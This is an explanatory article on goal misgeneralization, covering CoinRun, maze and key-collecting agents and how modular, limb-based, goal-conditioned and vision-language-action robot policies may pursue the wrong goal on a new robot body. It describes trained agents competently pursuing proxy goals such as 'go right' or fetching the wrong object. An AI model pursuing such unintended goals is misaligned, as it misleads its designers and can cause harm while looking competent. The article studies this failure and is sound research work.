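# Goal misgeneralization when compositional robot policies are moved to new bodies

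## What is goal misgeneralization, and why might a new body expose it?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine learning system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers first demonstrated it in 2021 and 2022, in simple video games. It has since become a practical question for robotics, because roboticists now train a single controller on many different machines and then try it on one it wasn't trained on. On the new machine, the controller may do its job, move ineffectively, or competently do the wrong job.

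A robot arm at a workbench is told to fetch a red cup. A learned function, called the policy, takes the camera image, the joint sensor readings and the instruction, and returns the next movement. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, write the policy as π(a | h, c), the probability of each action a given the history h of what the robot has observed and done, and a context c such as the instruction. Engineers can train a policy to reproduce a human operator's demonstrations. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error and engineers score each attempt with a number called the reward, such as 1 if the red cup arrives and 0 if it does not. Either way, the policy encounters a limited range of situations during training, some more often than others. These situations and their frequencies make up the training distribution.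 If the cup stood at the right-hand end of the bench in every training run, a cup at the left-hand end is outside that distribution.

A robot's body, also called its "embodiment" or "morphology" in robotics papers, is its physical form. In *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) include sensing, kinematics (how the joints can move), dynamics (how the machine responds to forces), geometry, motors and the control system. Engineers build compositional policies from parts, such as one module per limb, and can recombine the parts to suit another body. This makes such policies natural candidates for zero-shot transfer, which means using them on a new body or task without further training.

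### The coin at the end of the level

The experiments that introduced the term "goal misgeneralization" are toy cases with no robot and no change of body, so any conclusions about robots drawn from them rest on analogy.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun to measure how well trained agents cope with new levels. A program generates as many levels as needed. In each one, the character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and hitting any obstacle kills the character. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

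In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same moves and earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other. "Go right" was a proxy goal, meaning a goal that fits the training about as well as the intended one but differs from it in other situations. The recordings on the web page *coinrun videos* also show this in an agent trained with the coin only at the end of the level. It dodged monsters and obstacles and went to the end, but had earned nothing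 when time ran out.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline player that cycled at random through "right", "jump right" and "down right" got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points may come only from surviving longer, and in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, a player that cannot see the coin, and scored the outcomes differently, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. Their agent, too, missed the coin somewhat less often than its baseline, so neither result quite rules out that the coin slightly influenced the agent.

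Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Another agent in *coinrun videos* was trained with the coin at different places in the rightmost fifth of the level, which was enough to make it go for the coin wherever it was. The 100,000 original levels varied widely in terrain, but this did not help because the coin was always at the end of the level.

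"Go right" was a guess about what the agent had learned, as it might have been heading for the wall instead. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, a component that estimates during training how much reward is still to come, gave estimates that peaked just before the wall. The critic and the part of the agent that chose actions had learned different proxies. In policies made of several modules, it may not be obvious which module to examine to identify the goal.

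The same researchers produced the effect in other games. An agent trained in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. A little variety in training helped less than it had in CoinRun. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In a second maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, preferring colour to shape. Training had not distinguished the two, so whether this was a mistake depends on which one the designer intended as the goal.

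The last game had keys and chests. Opening a chest brought a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, though half the keys were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Even in training, collecting keys was never equivalent to the intended goal of opening chests. It was a useful step toward that goal, and the agent kept doing it when extra keys no longer helped.

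The coin example is still the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the term. Research on which goal an agent will learn is now done at a larger scale. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers more than 100 ways of training an agent, with over 250 test environments for each.

### What counts as a wrong goal

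Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by the agent's behaviour. It occurs when an agent in a situation unlike its training earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. They also define it statistically, by whether a goal-directed process explains the behaviour better than an undirected one.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add a condition that matters a great deal for robots. A policy's pursuit of something else shows that its goal is wrong only if the policy could have achieved the intended goal in the test. They also distinguish goal misgeneralization from faulty instructions. In CoinRun, the reward was correct because the agent received it only for getting the coin, but the agent still learned the wrong goal.

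Goal misgeneralization differs from a capability failure, in which the policy no longer acts competently towards any goal. In their slides on the subject, Langosco and colleagues illustrated a capability failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

The CoinRun agent may also have lacked a capability. Langosco and colleagues allow that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place might not recognise it elsewhere. The line between a wrong goal and a missing skill therefore depends on what counts as a skill. If recognising the target does, quite a few wrong goals become missing skills. But the agent could run, jump and dodge its way to almost any place in the level, and it used all of those abilities to reach a specific one. From the outside, this looks nothing like the behaviour of a disoriented agent, and the consequences differ too.

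In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) argue that training can settle on a proxy goal instead of the intended one when few training levels separate the two. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount C. If rewards are scaled so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others. Its average loss is therefore at most α. Real training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the optimum and α ≤ ε, it can stop at the proxy-following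 policy. When that policy is moved to a place where a larger share β of the levels are distinguishing, it can fall short of the best possible result by more than βC.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. With moved coins in 2% of the levels, an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 0.02 on average. A training process that accepts small losses could still produce such an agent, yet the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained did much better. The argument does explain why high training scores are weak evidence about the goal. It also explains the value of a distinguishing test, in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour.

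### Three outcomes for the red cup

Now suppose we replace the arm on the workbench with a type that was not included in training. A red cup and a blue bowl are on the bench, and the new arm can reach and hold both. The instruction is still to fetch the red cup.

If the arm brings the cup, both the skill and the goal have transferred to the new body. If it closes its gripper on the air beside the cup, knocks the cup over, or stops halfway with its elbow against the bench, that is a capability failure. If it reaches smoothly past the cup, picks up the blue bowl and delivers it, that is goal misgeneralization, provided the same policy could have fetched the cup with this arm.

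Real trials will be harder to interpret. An arm that heads straight for the bowl and then drops it has lost some of its skill, but it has probably also shown which object it was trying to get. Going for the bowl is hard to explain as poor control if the arm does it every time, from every starting position, though a single instance may be an accident.

Shah and colleagues' condition matters here. Suppose the new arm is shorter, the cup is out of reach at the back of the bench, and the policy fetches the bowl. This looks like skilled pursuit of the wrong object, but no policy could have fetched the cup with that arm, so the trial reveals little about the goal. Even when the arm can reach the cup, the policy may have no workable way of gripping it, because it was trained on other arms. This problem hardly came up in CoinRun, because the experimenters placed every coin where the character could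 get to it and the character's abilities never changed.

Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal is potentially worse than lost skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. Accidents are more serious for a robot than for a game character, since a heavy arm out of control can injure someone. But people usually notice when a robot fumbles, and they may miss the error when it neatly delivers the wrong object.

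Another reason to distinguish control failures from goal misgeneralization is that better control can help a policy pursue the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works and a learned estimate of which outcomes are valuable. A better world model will usually make the agent less clumsy, but if its value estimate is wrong, it will also plan more competently towards the wrong outcome. By analogy, a method that helps a policy control unfamiliar arms could turn some trials that ended in a knocked-over cup into successes and others into neat deliveries of a bowl. A drop in control failures would not show how many of each there were.

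### What a new body changes

A new CoinRun level has a different layout, but the character jumps as high as before and the buttons do the same things. A new robot changes the appearance together with reach, grasp or control. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes this from an ordinary domain shift, in which the robot stays the same and only the lighting, the background or the look of the objects changes.

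A new body changes the observations because the sensors sit elsewhere and because the robot sees itself. *RL-ViGen* (2023) notes that the robot's own body fills a substantial part of the camera image. The benchmark also tested transfer to unseen bodies in simulation, where policies trained on the Panda arm had to control two other arms, the KUKA IIWA and the Kinova3. No algorithm did well, even though the controller kept the meaning of each action the same across all three arms, which should have made the transfer easier. Because the benchmark measured performance, its results don't show whether the arms fumbled the task or competently did something else.

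Actions are also hard to transfer between bodies. One arm has six joints and another seven, and a command that closes two fingers has no obvious meaning for a suction cup. Engineers often avoid this problem by having the policy specify where the hand should go and leaving the joints to a lower-level controller. Even then the dynamics differ, so a heavier arm may overshoot where a lighter one stops. The survey of the embodiment gap lists contact with objects and recovery from errors among the things that can go wrong on another robot that uses the same action representation.

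*OXE-AugE* (2025), a project that extends robot training data to more bodies, acknowledges that differences in size, shape and material can make different strategies feasible. For example, a wide gripper can hold the red cup around the outside, while a narrow one may have to pinch the rim. A change in how the robot moves is therefore not evidence that its goal has changed, so a fair test has to look at which object the robot goes for and where it ends up.

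A new body can separate goals that training never separated, even if nothing in the room has moved. In a hypothetical case, the red cup always stood at the training arm's full reach, with a blue bowl behind it. The rule "stretch out and grasp what is there" then worked as well as "grasp the red cup". With a longer arm, the first rule leads to the bowl. That rule is the robotic counterpart of "go right". The same bench can therefore distinguish between two goals on a new body even if it could not on the training body.

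The argument of Abdel Sadek and colleagues applies only partly to new bodies. They define levels as settings of free parameters, which can describe some features of a body, such as an arm's length or weight. But in their mathematical setup, all levels have the same set of actions, and two robots may not. The argument fits best where a common command, such as a position for the hand, works on every body. Their experiments used small grid worlds and did not test unseen bodies.

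### When the body gives away the task

A policy can also learn to infer the goal from the robot's body. Suppose the training data come from two robots. A long white arm always fetched the red cup, and a short black arm always fetched the blue bowl, each with the correct instruction. The policy can succeed on every example by following the instruction, or by ignoring it and choosing the object based on which arm is visible in the image. The policy is then moved to a third arm, short and black like the second but of a different make, and the instruction is to fetch the red cup. If the policy has learned the link between arm and object, it will fetch the blue bowl, perhaps very competently.

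The general form of a policy does not prevent this. In the notation of Mehta and colleagues, the context c may hold a language instruction, a picture of the goal or a description of the robot's body, all of which help to predict the right action. If body and task always varied together in training, the data do not show which of them the action should depend on. A policy that relies on the robot's body has then learned a shortcut, because it uses a feature that accompanied the right action without determining it.

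Large collections of robot data give this worry some practical basis, though they do not settle it. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the Open X-Embodiment collection pools data from 22 robots at 21 institutions and covers 527 skills. If laboratories tend to record their own robots doing their own tasks, body and task will be linked across the pool even though no one planned it. *Physical AI* warns that putting the data into a standard format cannot by itself resolve the differences between bodies. Nor would it remove the link between body and task, since the white arm would still be paired with cups and the black arm with bowls.

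Breaking the link between the arm's appearance and the task requires showing the same task on different bodies. OXE-AugE partly does this by painting other robots into existing recordings, which produced more than 4.4 million trajectories with nine robot bodies. Fine-tuning two existing robot models on these data raised their success rates by up to 45% on unseen combinations of robot and gripper. Part of the gain may come from weakening the link, but success rates don't distinguish that from better control. The method also assumes that every painted-in robot could do the task with a similar strategy.

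Moving a policy to a new body does not always change the goal it pursues. In *Kinetix* (2024), a trained agent had to steer bodies built from simple shapes and motors towards a target that appeared at different positions along the top of a simulated scene. With three hand-designed bodies (a car, a snake and a thruster), the body's final position followed the target's, as expected if the agent was pursuing the intended goal. With bodies drawn from 2,000 random designs, the correlation was still positive but weaker. Some of those bodies may have barely been able to move in the required direction, and the correlation does not distinguish a body that failed to reach the target from one that the agent steered somewhere else.

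## How does a policy built from parts control a body it has never seen, and where is its goal held?

When an arm delivers a blue bowl instead of a red cup, an engineer will want to know which part of the policy caused the error. The answer depends on the policy's design. Some policies receive the goal as an input, such as a target position or an instruction, so the engineer can change the input and see whether the behaviour changes. In other policies, the goal exists only in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the engineer has to swap a module or retrain the policy to change it.

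Tests on "new bodies" use either a body that was absent from training or an unseen pair, meaning a body and a task that each appeared in training but never together. Unseen pairs are easier because every part of the policy has had some relevant training. Most of the evidence on modular policies for robot arms comes from unseen pairs, while the evidence on entirely unseen bodies comes mostly from simulated creatures that run.

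### A module for the task and a module for the robot

Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, built each policy from two neural networks. They divided the observations in the same way. The robot's share, o_R, contains its joint angles and velocities. The task's share, o_T, contains camera images or object positions, together with the position of the arm's tip. For robot r and task k, the motor command is, apart from some random variation,

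f_r( g_k(o_T), o_R )

The task module g_k turns the task observations into a list of numbers, and the robot module f_r combines that list with the joint readings to produce the command. Every robot that does task k uses the same g_k, and every task on robot r uses the same f_r. For a new pairing of task and robot, an engineer joins a task module and a robot module that have never been used together. The numbers in the list have no prescribed meaning; whatever they encode develops during training.

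Devin and colleagues assume that every robot can do every task. This assumption rules out failures that no policy could have avoided, such as when the short arm can't reach the cup at the back of the bench.

Their first experiment had three simulated arms and four coloured blocks, with a separate task module for reaching each colour. They trained 11 of the 12 combinations, leaving out the four-link arm reaching for the black block. When they joined that arm's robot module to the black block's task module, the arm's tip finished 0.08 to 0.28 units from the black block, depending on the test position. With a random network, it finished 1.16 to 1.35 units away. With the same robot module and a task module for another colour, it finished 1.65 to 2.41 units away, worse than random. This is consistent with the other task module steering the arm towards its own block, but the distances don't show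 where the arm went.

In this design, the goal is held in the task module's weights. No input specifies the colour, and the engineer changes the goal by plugging in a different task module, g_k.

The other results were mixed. A four-link arm that had never practised pushing a block got it within 0.19 to 0.48 units of the target, compared with 0.94 to 1.79 for a random network. A three-link arm that had never practised pulling a drawer sideways failed to do so zero-shot, though the combined policy was a good starting point for further training.

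The separation between the modules can also break down. Devin and colleagues warn that with only a few robots and tasks, a robot module may divide into "receptors" for the particular tasks it has met. Part of the goal has then moved into the robot module. For example, if a black arm's module has only ever received the code for fetching bowls, it might still produce the bowl-fetching movement when attached to the module for fetching cups. Devin and colleagues discouraged this by keeping the code short and by setting random parts of the network to zero during training.

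A different problem arises when the modules come from separate training runs. In *Policy Stitching*, Jian, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained the same robot on the same task several times from different random starting points. The task modules produced codes that were roughly rotated or mirrored copies of one another. A robot module from one run therefore receives the right information from another run's task module, but in the wrong coordinates.

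Their solution is to describe each situation by its resemblance to a fixed set of reference situations, called anchors. If e_s is the task module's code for situation s, and e_1 to e_128 are its codes for 128 anchors, the robot module receives

( sim(e_s, e_1), sim(e_s, e_2), …, sim(e_s, e_128) )

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two codes. Rotating or mirroring all the codes together leaves these angles unchanged, so modules from separate runs end up with a common interface. To choose the anchors, Jian and colleagues collected situations from two earlier policies, sorted them into 128 clusters and took the one nearest the centre of each.

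Here the goal is partly an input. The task module receives the object's target position, while the robot module receives only the joint angles and the code. But the input doesn't specify that the object should go to the target; that part of the goal is still in the weights.

In simulation, Jian and colleagues tested eight unseen pairs, using a Panda arm with either all its joints free or one of two joints locked. The stitched policies completed 2.1% to 26.9% of the trials and touched the object in 14.7% to 99.9%. The older method of Devin and colleagues completed 2.9% to 11.8%. On a real UR5 arm, Jian and colleagues combined a module that had learned to push a cube with one joint locked and the intact arm's module, which had learned to push a cylinder. The combined policy pushed the cube to its target in 40% of 20 trials and touched it in all of them. Without the anchors, the arm touched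 the cube in 75% of trials but never pushed it to the target.

In one simulated pair, the arm touched the object 99.9% of the time but succeeded only 24.4% of the time. It may have pushed clumsily or pushed well towards the wrong place, which is a real possibility when the target position passes through a code that might not line up. The two rates don't distinguish between these explanations. Jian and colleagues watched the trials and report that the stitched arms usually tried to push the object to its target, whereas arms without the anchors touched it and then made no consistent attempt. They caution that the two modules were trained as one network, so the names "task" and "robot" describe their main functions and don't guarantee a clean separation.

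More modules make finer recombination possible. Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, worked with CompoSuite, a simulated benchmark that combines four robot arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives into 256 tasks. Their policy has 16 modules, one for each element, and uses four at a time in a fixed order of obstacle, object, objective and robot. In a formula, the action is

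R( s_robot, G( s_goal, O( s_object, B( s_obstacle ) ) ) )

where B, O, G and R are the chosen obstacle, object, objective and robot modules, and each s is the part of the observation that belongs to that module. After the first, each module processes its own part of the observation and then combines it with the output of the module before. The objective module determines whether the arm pushes the object, picks and places it, puts it on a shelf or drops it in a bin. This is the nearest thing to a labelled compartment for the goal in any of these designs.

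Hussing and colleagues trained the modular policy to imitate expert behaviour on 224 of the tasks and tested it on the other 32. It succeeded in 88% of the unseen combinations, compared with 73% for an ordinary network trained on the same data. But every arm had appeared in many of the training tasks. When the training set included only one task on the IIWA arm and 55 on other arms, success on the remaining 63 IIWA tasks was 11% with modules and 2% without. On the tasks used in training, the modular policy still had a 98% success rate and the ordinary network 95%.

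In that restricted test, the IIWA arm had appeared in training with only one object, one obstacle and one objective. As with the white arm that always fetched the red cup, a robot module trained this way could have learned part of the objective. Restricting the objective had a similar effect. When only one training task involved picking and placing, success on the other pick-and-place tasks was 13% with modules and 6% without. The objective module evidently needs varied training too. The scores do not show whether the failed arms fumbled the task or carried out another objective.

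### One module for every limb

A policy with a separate module for each robot has no module for a robot it was not trained on. One way around this is to use the same small network for every limb of every body, so that a new body is a new arrangement of parts the network already controls.

Huang, Mordatch and Pathak (2020), in *One Policy to Control Them All*, called their version Shared Modular Policies. They treat a body as a tree with the torso at its root. Each limb's network receives only local readings, namely the limb's position, velocity and rotation and the range of its joint. Messages between neighbouring limbs coordinate the movement. They travel first from the ends of the limbs to the torso, and then back out:

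u_k = U( s_k, upward messages from the limbs attached below k )

(a_k, d_k) = D( u_k, downward message from the limb above k )

Here s_k is what limb k senses, u_k and d_k are its upward and downward messages, and a_k is the turning force at its joint. U and D are small networks that all limbs share. Each message is a list of 32 numbers. The design gives no limb a special role, but the torso receives messages from the whole body before it sends any back, so in practice it can coordinate the other limbs. Huang and colleagues found that the torso's message rises and falls in step with the creature's gait.

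The bodies were standard two-dimensional walkers, humanoids, hoppers and cheetahs with limbs removed, and a fifth of these variants were kept back for testing. With messages in both directions, the policy earned high rewards on these unseen bodies. On the training bodies, one-way messages were enough for some walkers with four to seven limbs, but not for walkers with two or three, which need a different gait. When several kinds of body were trained together, the policy was rewarded for distance along one axis and for staying alive, and penalized for large forces.

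Gupta, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *MetaMorph*, replaced neighbour-to-neighbour messages with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They used bodies from UNIMAL, a family of simulated creatures with a spherical head and cylindrical limbs, and trained one policy on 100 of them. Each limb becomes a token, a list of numbers that combines its current readings with a fixed description of its size, density, joints and motors. The policy starts by forming

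m₀ = [ φ(s₁), φ(s₂), …, φ(s_N) ] + W_pos

where s₁ to s_N are the data for the N limbs, φ is the same learned function for all of them, and W_pos adds a learned marker for each place in the list. The limbs appear in a fixed order, which follows each branch of the body to its end before starting the next. Every layer of the transformer then updates the list in two steps:

m′ = MSA(LN(m)) + m

m_new = MLP(LN(m′)) + m′

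LN rescales the numbers, and MLP is a small network that processes each limb separately. MSA, or multi-head self-attention, is the step in which limbs exchange information. Each limb produces a query, a key and a value, and the step computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the limbs' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The better limb i's query matches limb j's key, the more of limb j's value goes into limb i's new representation. Any limb can therefore draw on any other directly, without waiting for messages to pass along the body. A final shared network turns each limb's representation into commands for its joints. On rough ground, it also receives a map of the terrain's height.

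Gupta and colleagues tested the policy on 100 unseen bodies and reported strong zero-shot performance. With further training, the policy reached a given score on these bodies two to three times faster than one trained from scratch. It also worked on altered versions of the training bodies, such as heavier or differently shaped ones. Performance fell more when the joints' range of motion changed, presumably because this can require a different gait. A version given no description of the body failed to control the varied training bodies at all.

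Xiong, Beck and Whiteson (2023), in *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation*, argue that MetaMorph makes too little use of that description. For a given limb, the description never changes, so feeding it in next to the sensor readings only adds a constant to the limb's first representation. In their version, ModuMorph, a second network reads the description c of each limb and generates the weights for processing that limb's data x:

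e = W(c) x + b(c)

Two limbs with different descriptions can now respond quite differently to the same reading. ModuMorph also computes the queries and keys from the descriptions alone, so each body has a fixed pattern of which limbs attend to which, and only the information they exchange varies over time.

On unseen bodies, ModuMorph raised the average return (total reward per trial) from 1,384 to 1,490 on flat ground and from 866 to 1,133 among obstacles. On a slope, MetaMorph scored 27, a version corrected by Xiong and colleagues scored 312, and ModuMorph scored 403. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained directly on the test bodies would still do much better.

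Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control*, point out that even a detailed description leaves things out. For example, it doesn't state directly which limbs connect to which, or how much one limb's movement affects another. A policy can learn some of this by moving and observing the result, so they gave each limb a memory:

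h_t = RNN( o_t, a_(t−1), h_(t−1) )

Every limb uses the same network to update its memory h_t from what it senses now, its last action and its previous memory. On 70 bodies with unseen arrangements of limbs, ModuMorph did better with this memory than without it in all four environments. The improvement held for most of the test bodies and did not depend on a few large gains.

Rao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RecMorph*, use a similar kind of network for a different purpose. Here the recurrence runs along the list of limbs within a single moment, and starts afresh at the next one. For limb j, with u_j as its processed data, the forward and backward passes are

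→h_j = tanh( A→ →h_(j−1) + B→ u_j + b→ )

←h_j = tanh( A← ←h_(j+1) + B← u_j + b← )

The policy joins the two results, adjusts them to suit the limb, and adds them to the information it already had about that limb. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of limbs, whereas attention's grows faster because it compares every limb with every other. RecMorph had the highest average training return in all five UNIMAL tasks that Rao and colleagues tested, and it transferred well to unseen arrangements of limbs.

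### A goal that is no input at all

In the usual running task, none of these limb-based policies receives its goal as an input. Engwegen and colleagues list all 16 features that a limb receives, including position, speed, orientation, mass, shape and motor gearing, and none of them specifies a direction, target or task.

Xiong and colleagues trained two policies on level ground, one to cover distance and the other to visit as many squares of a grid as possible. Both policies received the same kinds of input: readings from the body and a description of it. Nothing in these inputs indicated whether to run or explore, so the difference between the two goals must lie entirely in the weights.

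Gupta and colleagues call the information about the body a "task identifier" because they treat controlling each body as a separate task. This does no harm while all the bodies have the same goal, but the design cannot separate information about the body from information about the goal. If some bodies had been trained to run and others to explore, the policy could have succeeded by using each body's description to choose between the two goals. It would then have given an unseen body the goal of the training bodies whose descriptions were most like its own.

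Measurements on RecMorph suggest that information about the body would be available for such a shortcut. Rao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the robot from the policy's internal representations. Their accuracy fell from 84% before the limbs exchanged information to 61% afterwards, so a good deal of information about the robot's identity remained. Since all the bodies had the same goal, the experiment can't show whether the policy would have used this information to choose a goal.

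A goal held only in the weights is also hard to identify from performance on a new body. Gupta and colleagues tested MetaMorph on a task called Escape, in which a creature starts in the middle of a bowl surrounded by small hills and has to get as far from the starting point as it can. The policy had trained on running forward over rough ground, and nothing in its input indicated the new task, yet it did well zero-shot, even on unseen bodies. The simplest explanation is that it kept running forward, which is also a good way to get out of a bowl, so its success on Escape doesn't show which goal it was pursuing.

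The way a robot's body is described can also hurt a policy's performance. A list of limbs has to put the branches of the body in some order, and that order is arbitrary. When Rao and colleagues reordered branches that join the body at the same place, without changing the robot itself, RecMorph's return fell by 61% to 64%. Shuffling these branches during training as well reduced the loss to between 4% and 7%. MetaMorph's performance can also collapse when its description of the robot is rewritten. A poor score on a new body may therefore reflect how an engineer described the body more than how it moves.

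### The goal as a place or a command

According to *A System for Morphology-Task Generalization via Unified Representation and Behavior Distillation* (Furuta, Iwasawa and colleagues, 2022), most earlier work on policies for many bodies considered only running. The paper instead proposes a morphology-task graph, which represents both the body and the goal. In one version, the target coordinates are extra features of the limb that has to reach them. In the other, each goal is a separate node from the limbs.

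This allows one policy to handle several tasks. To reach, a creature places a leg on a target. To touch, it brings its torso into contact with a movable ball and tries not to knock it away. The "twister" tasks set up to three targets at once, such as a position on the ground for one leg and a height for another. In each case, the reward is the negative of the distance between the relevant part of the body and its goal:

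r(s, s_g) = −d(s, s_g)

Furuta and colleagues first trained a separate policy for each combination of body and task, then trained a single policy to imitate them all. Their benchmark has more than 180 such combinations, with ants, centipedes, claws, worms and UNIMAL creatures. A transformer with separate goal nodes did 23% better than the alternatives across the training tasks. It also improved zero-shot transfer by 14% to 18% and performance after further training by 50% to 55%. A smaller distance to the goal could reflect better movement, better use of the goal node, or both, so the gains alone do not show how closely the policy follows its stated goal.

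An explicit goal makes that easier to test, because an experimenter can keep the body still, move the target and see whether the leg follows. If the goal is held only in the weights, the experimenter has nothing comparable to move.

The goal input still has to refer to something on the new body. In the morphology-task graph, reaching concerns the end of a limb and touching concerns the torso. If the new creature has six legs instead of four, the designer has to decide which leg should reach the target, and the policy may use a different one. The policy may also ignore the goal input. If long-legged bodies always had distant targets in training, a policy could do fairly well by inferring the target's distance from the length of its legs. On a long-legged body with a nearby target, it would then walk competently past the target.

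For walking robots, the explicit goal is often a velocity command, such as "forward at one metre per second". *PolyMorph* (2026) uses such commands, as does the version of RecMorph that Rao and colleagues trained on four models of four-legged robot. In simulation, this single RecMorph policy had a root-mean-square speed error of 0.156 metres per second, compared with 0.276 for policies trained separately for each robot. Another RecMorph policy drove two physical robots, the Go1 and the Go2, through 40 trials without a fall. The simulation comparison used the same four models for training and testing, so it shows that one policy can control several bodies but does not test the policy on an unseen one.

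In simulation, the policy trained on all four models fell in 77% of trials on slippery ground, up from 7%, and its error rose to 0.907 metres per second. The commands had not changed, so this looks like a capability failure. The cause here was a change of surface, but a new body that upsets the robot's balance could produce the same pattern. The command still provides a fixed standard to compare the movement with. A robot that walks steadily at the wrong speed and one that keeps falling both have large errors, but their speed records will look quite different.

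### The goal in words

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes camera images and a written instruction and produces actions. VLAs for several kinds of robot commonly have a large shared trunk with smaller parts for each body. In outline, the action is

D_r( T(image, instruction), q )

where T is the shared trunk, q is the robot's joint readings, and D_r is the part that produces commands for robot r. The structure resembles that of Devin and colleagues, with one trunk and a sentence in place of a separate module for each task. In principle, an engineer can change the goal from the cup to the bowl by changing one noun.

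The policy's weights still determine what it does with the noun. The images usually show part of the robot, so the trunk could learn the same shortcut as in the example of the white and black arms. The body-specific part could also learn to favor the tasks that its own robot used to do, like the receptors that Devin and colleagues warn about. An instruction that states the designers' intended goal therefore doesn't prove that the policy pursues it.

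An entirely new robot has no D_r. Engineers can borrow the part from a similar robot, or use a common format for actions, such as hand positions. Engwegen and colleagues note that large models trained on robot demonstrations show promise on the bodies in those demonstrations, but that zero-shot control of other robots remains very difficult.

Unseen pairs of task and robot are again a milder test. Being-H0.5, a VLA for many kinds of robot, had a low but nonzero success rate on tasks it had learned only on other robots, so at least some knowledge of the tasks transferred between bodies. As with CompoSuite, we can't tell from the success rate what happened in the failed trials.

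### What more training bodies can and cannot do

Policies transfer much better when they are trained on more bodies. Engwegen and colleagues trained policies on 25, 50, 75 and 100 UNIMAL creatures, and performance on unseen creatures improved as the number grew. The advantage of adding memory to ModuMorph also grew, especially on the slope. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (Ai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend with about 1,000 generated bodies.

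This encouraging pattern comes from locomotion, and transfer has proved harder for robot arms. Policies often fail to transfer on *AnyBody*, a benchmark of reaching and pushing that includes arms with link structures unlike those in training. Part of the reason may be that there are many adequate ways to run, and even an awkward gait earns some reward for the ground it covers, whereas pushing an object to a particular spot requires the hand to be in the right place at the right moment.

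Training on more bodies can also help determine which goal a policy learns, but only if the possible goals lead to different behavior on some of those bodies. Suppose a policy could learn either "run forward" or "move in the direction of the longest limb". If the longest limb points forward on all the training bodies, both rules earn the same reward. A body whose longest limb points backwards would distinguish them, and a large, varied collection will probably include some. But "run forward" and "get away from the starting point" lead to the same behavior on every body. The varied terrain in CoinRun had the same limitation. Training has to vary the task as well to distinguish such goals.

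The four designs differ in where the goal is and in what a new body can upset:

| Design | Where the goal is | What a new body can disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Separate task and robot modules | In the weights of the task or objective module, sometimes with a target position as input | The code between the modules; a robot module that has absorbed part of a task; an entirely new robot has no module |
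| One shared module for all limbs, trained to run | Only in the weights, with no goal among the inputs | The gait; the order and content of the body's description; any link in the weights between body shape and direction |
| Goal node or velocity command | In an explicit input, which the weights may or may not follow | Which limb the goal refers to; the skill needed to carry out the command; any link between body and usual target |
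| VLA with a shared trunk and body-specific parts | In the instruction, as the trunk interprets it | The robot's appearance in the images; the body-specific part, which may be missing, borrowed or tied to old tasks |

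## When a policy does badly on a new body, has it lost its skill or its goal?

Most studies of transfer between bodies report only success rates or returns, which do not separate lost skill from a wrong goal.

The picking task in *RDT2* (2026) combined an unseen robot with unseen objects, scenes and instructions. A trial succeeded if the robot grasped the correct object, lifted it at least 10 centimetres and held it for three seconds. Holding the wrong object firmly and dropping the right one therefore both counted as failures, with the same score.

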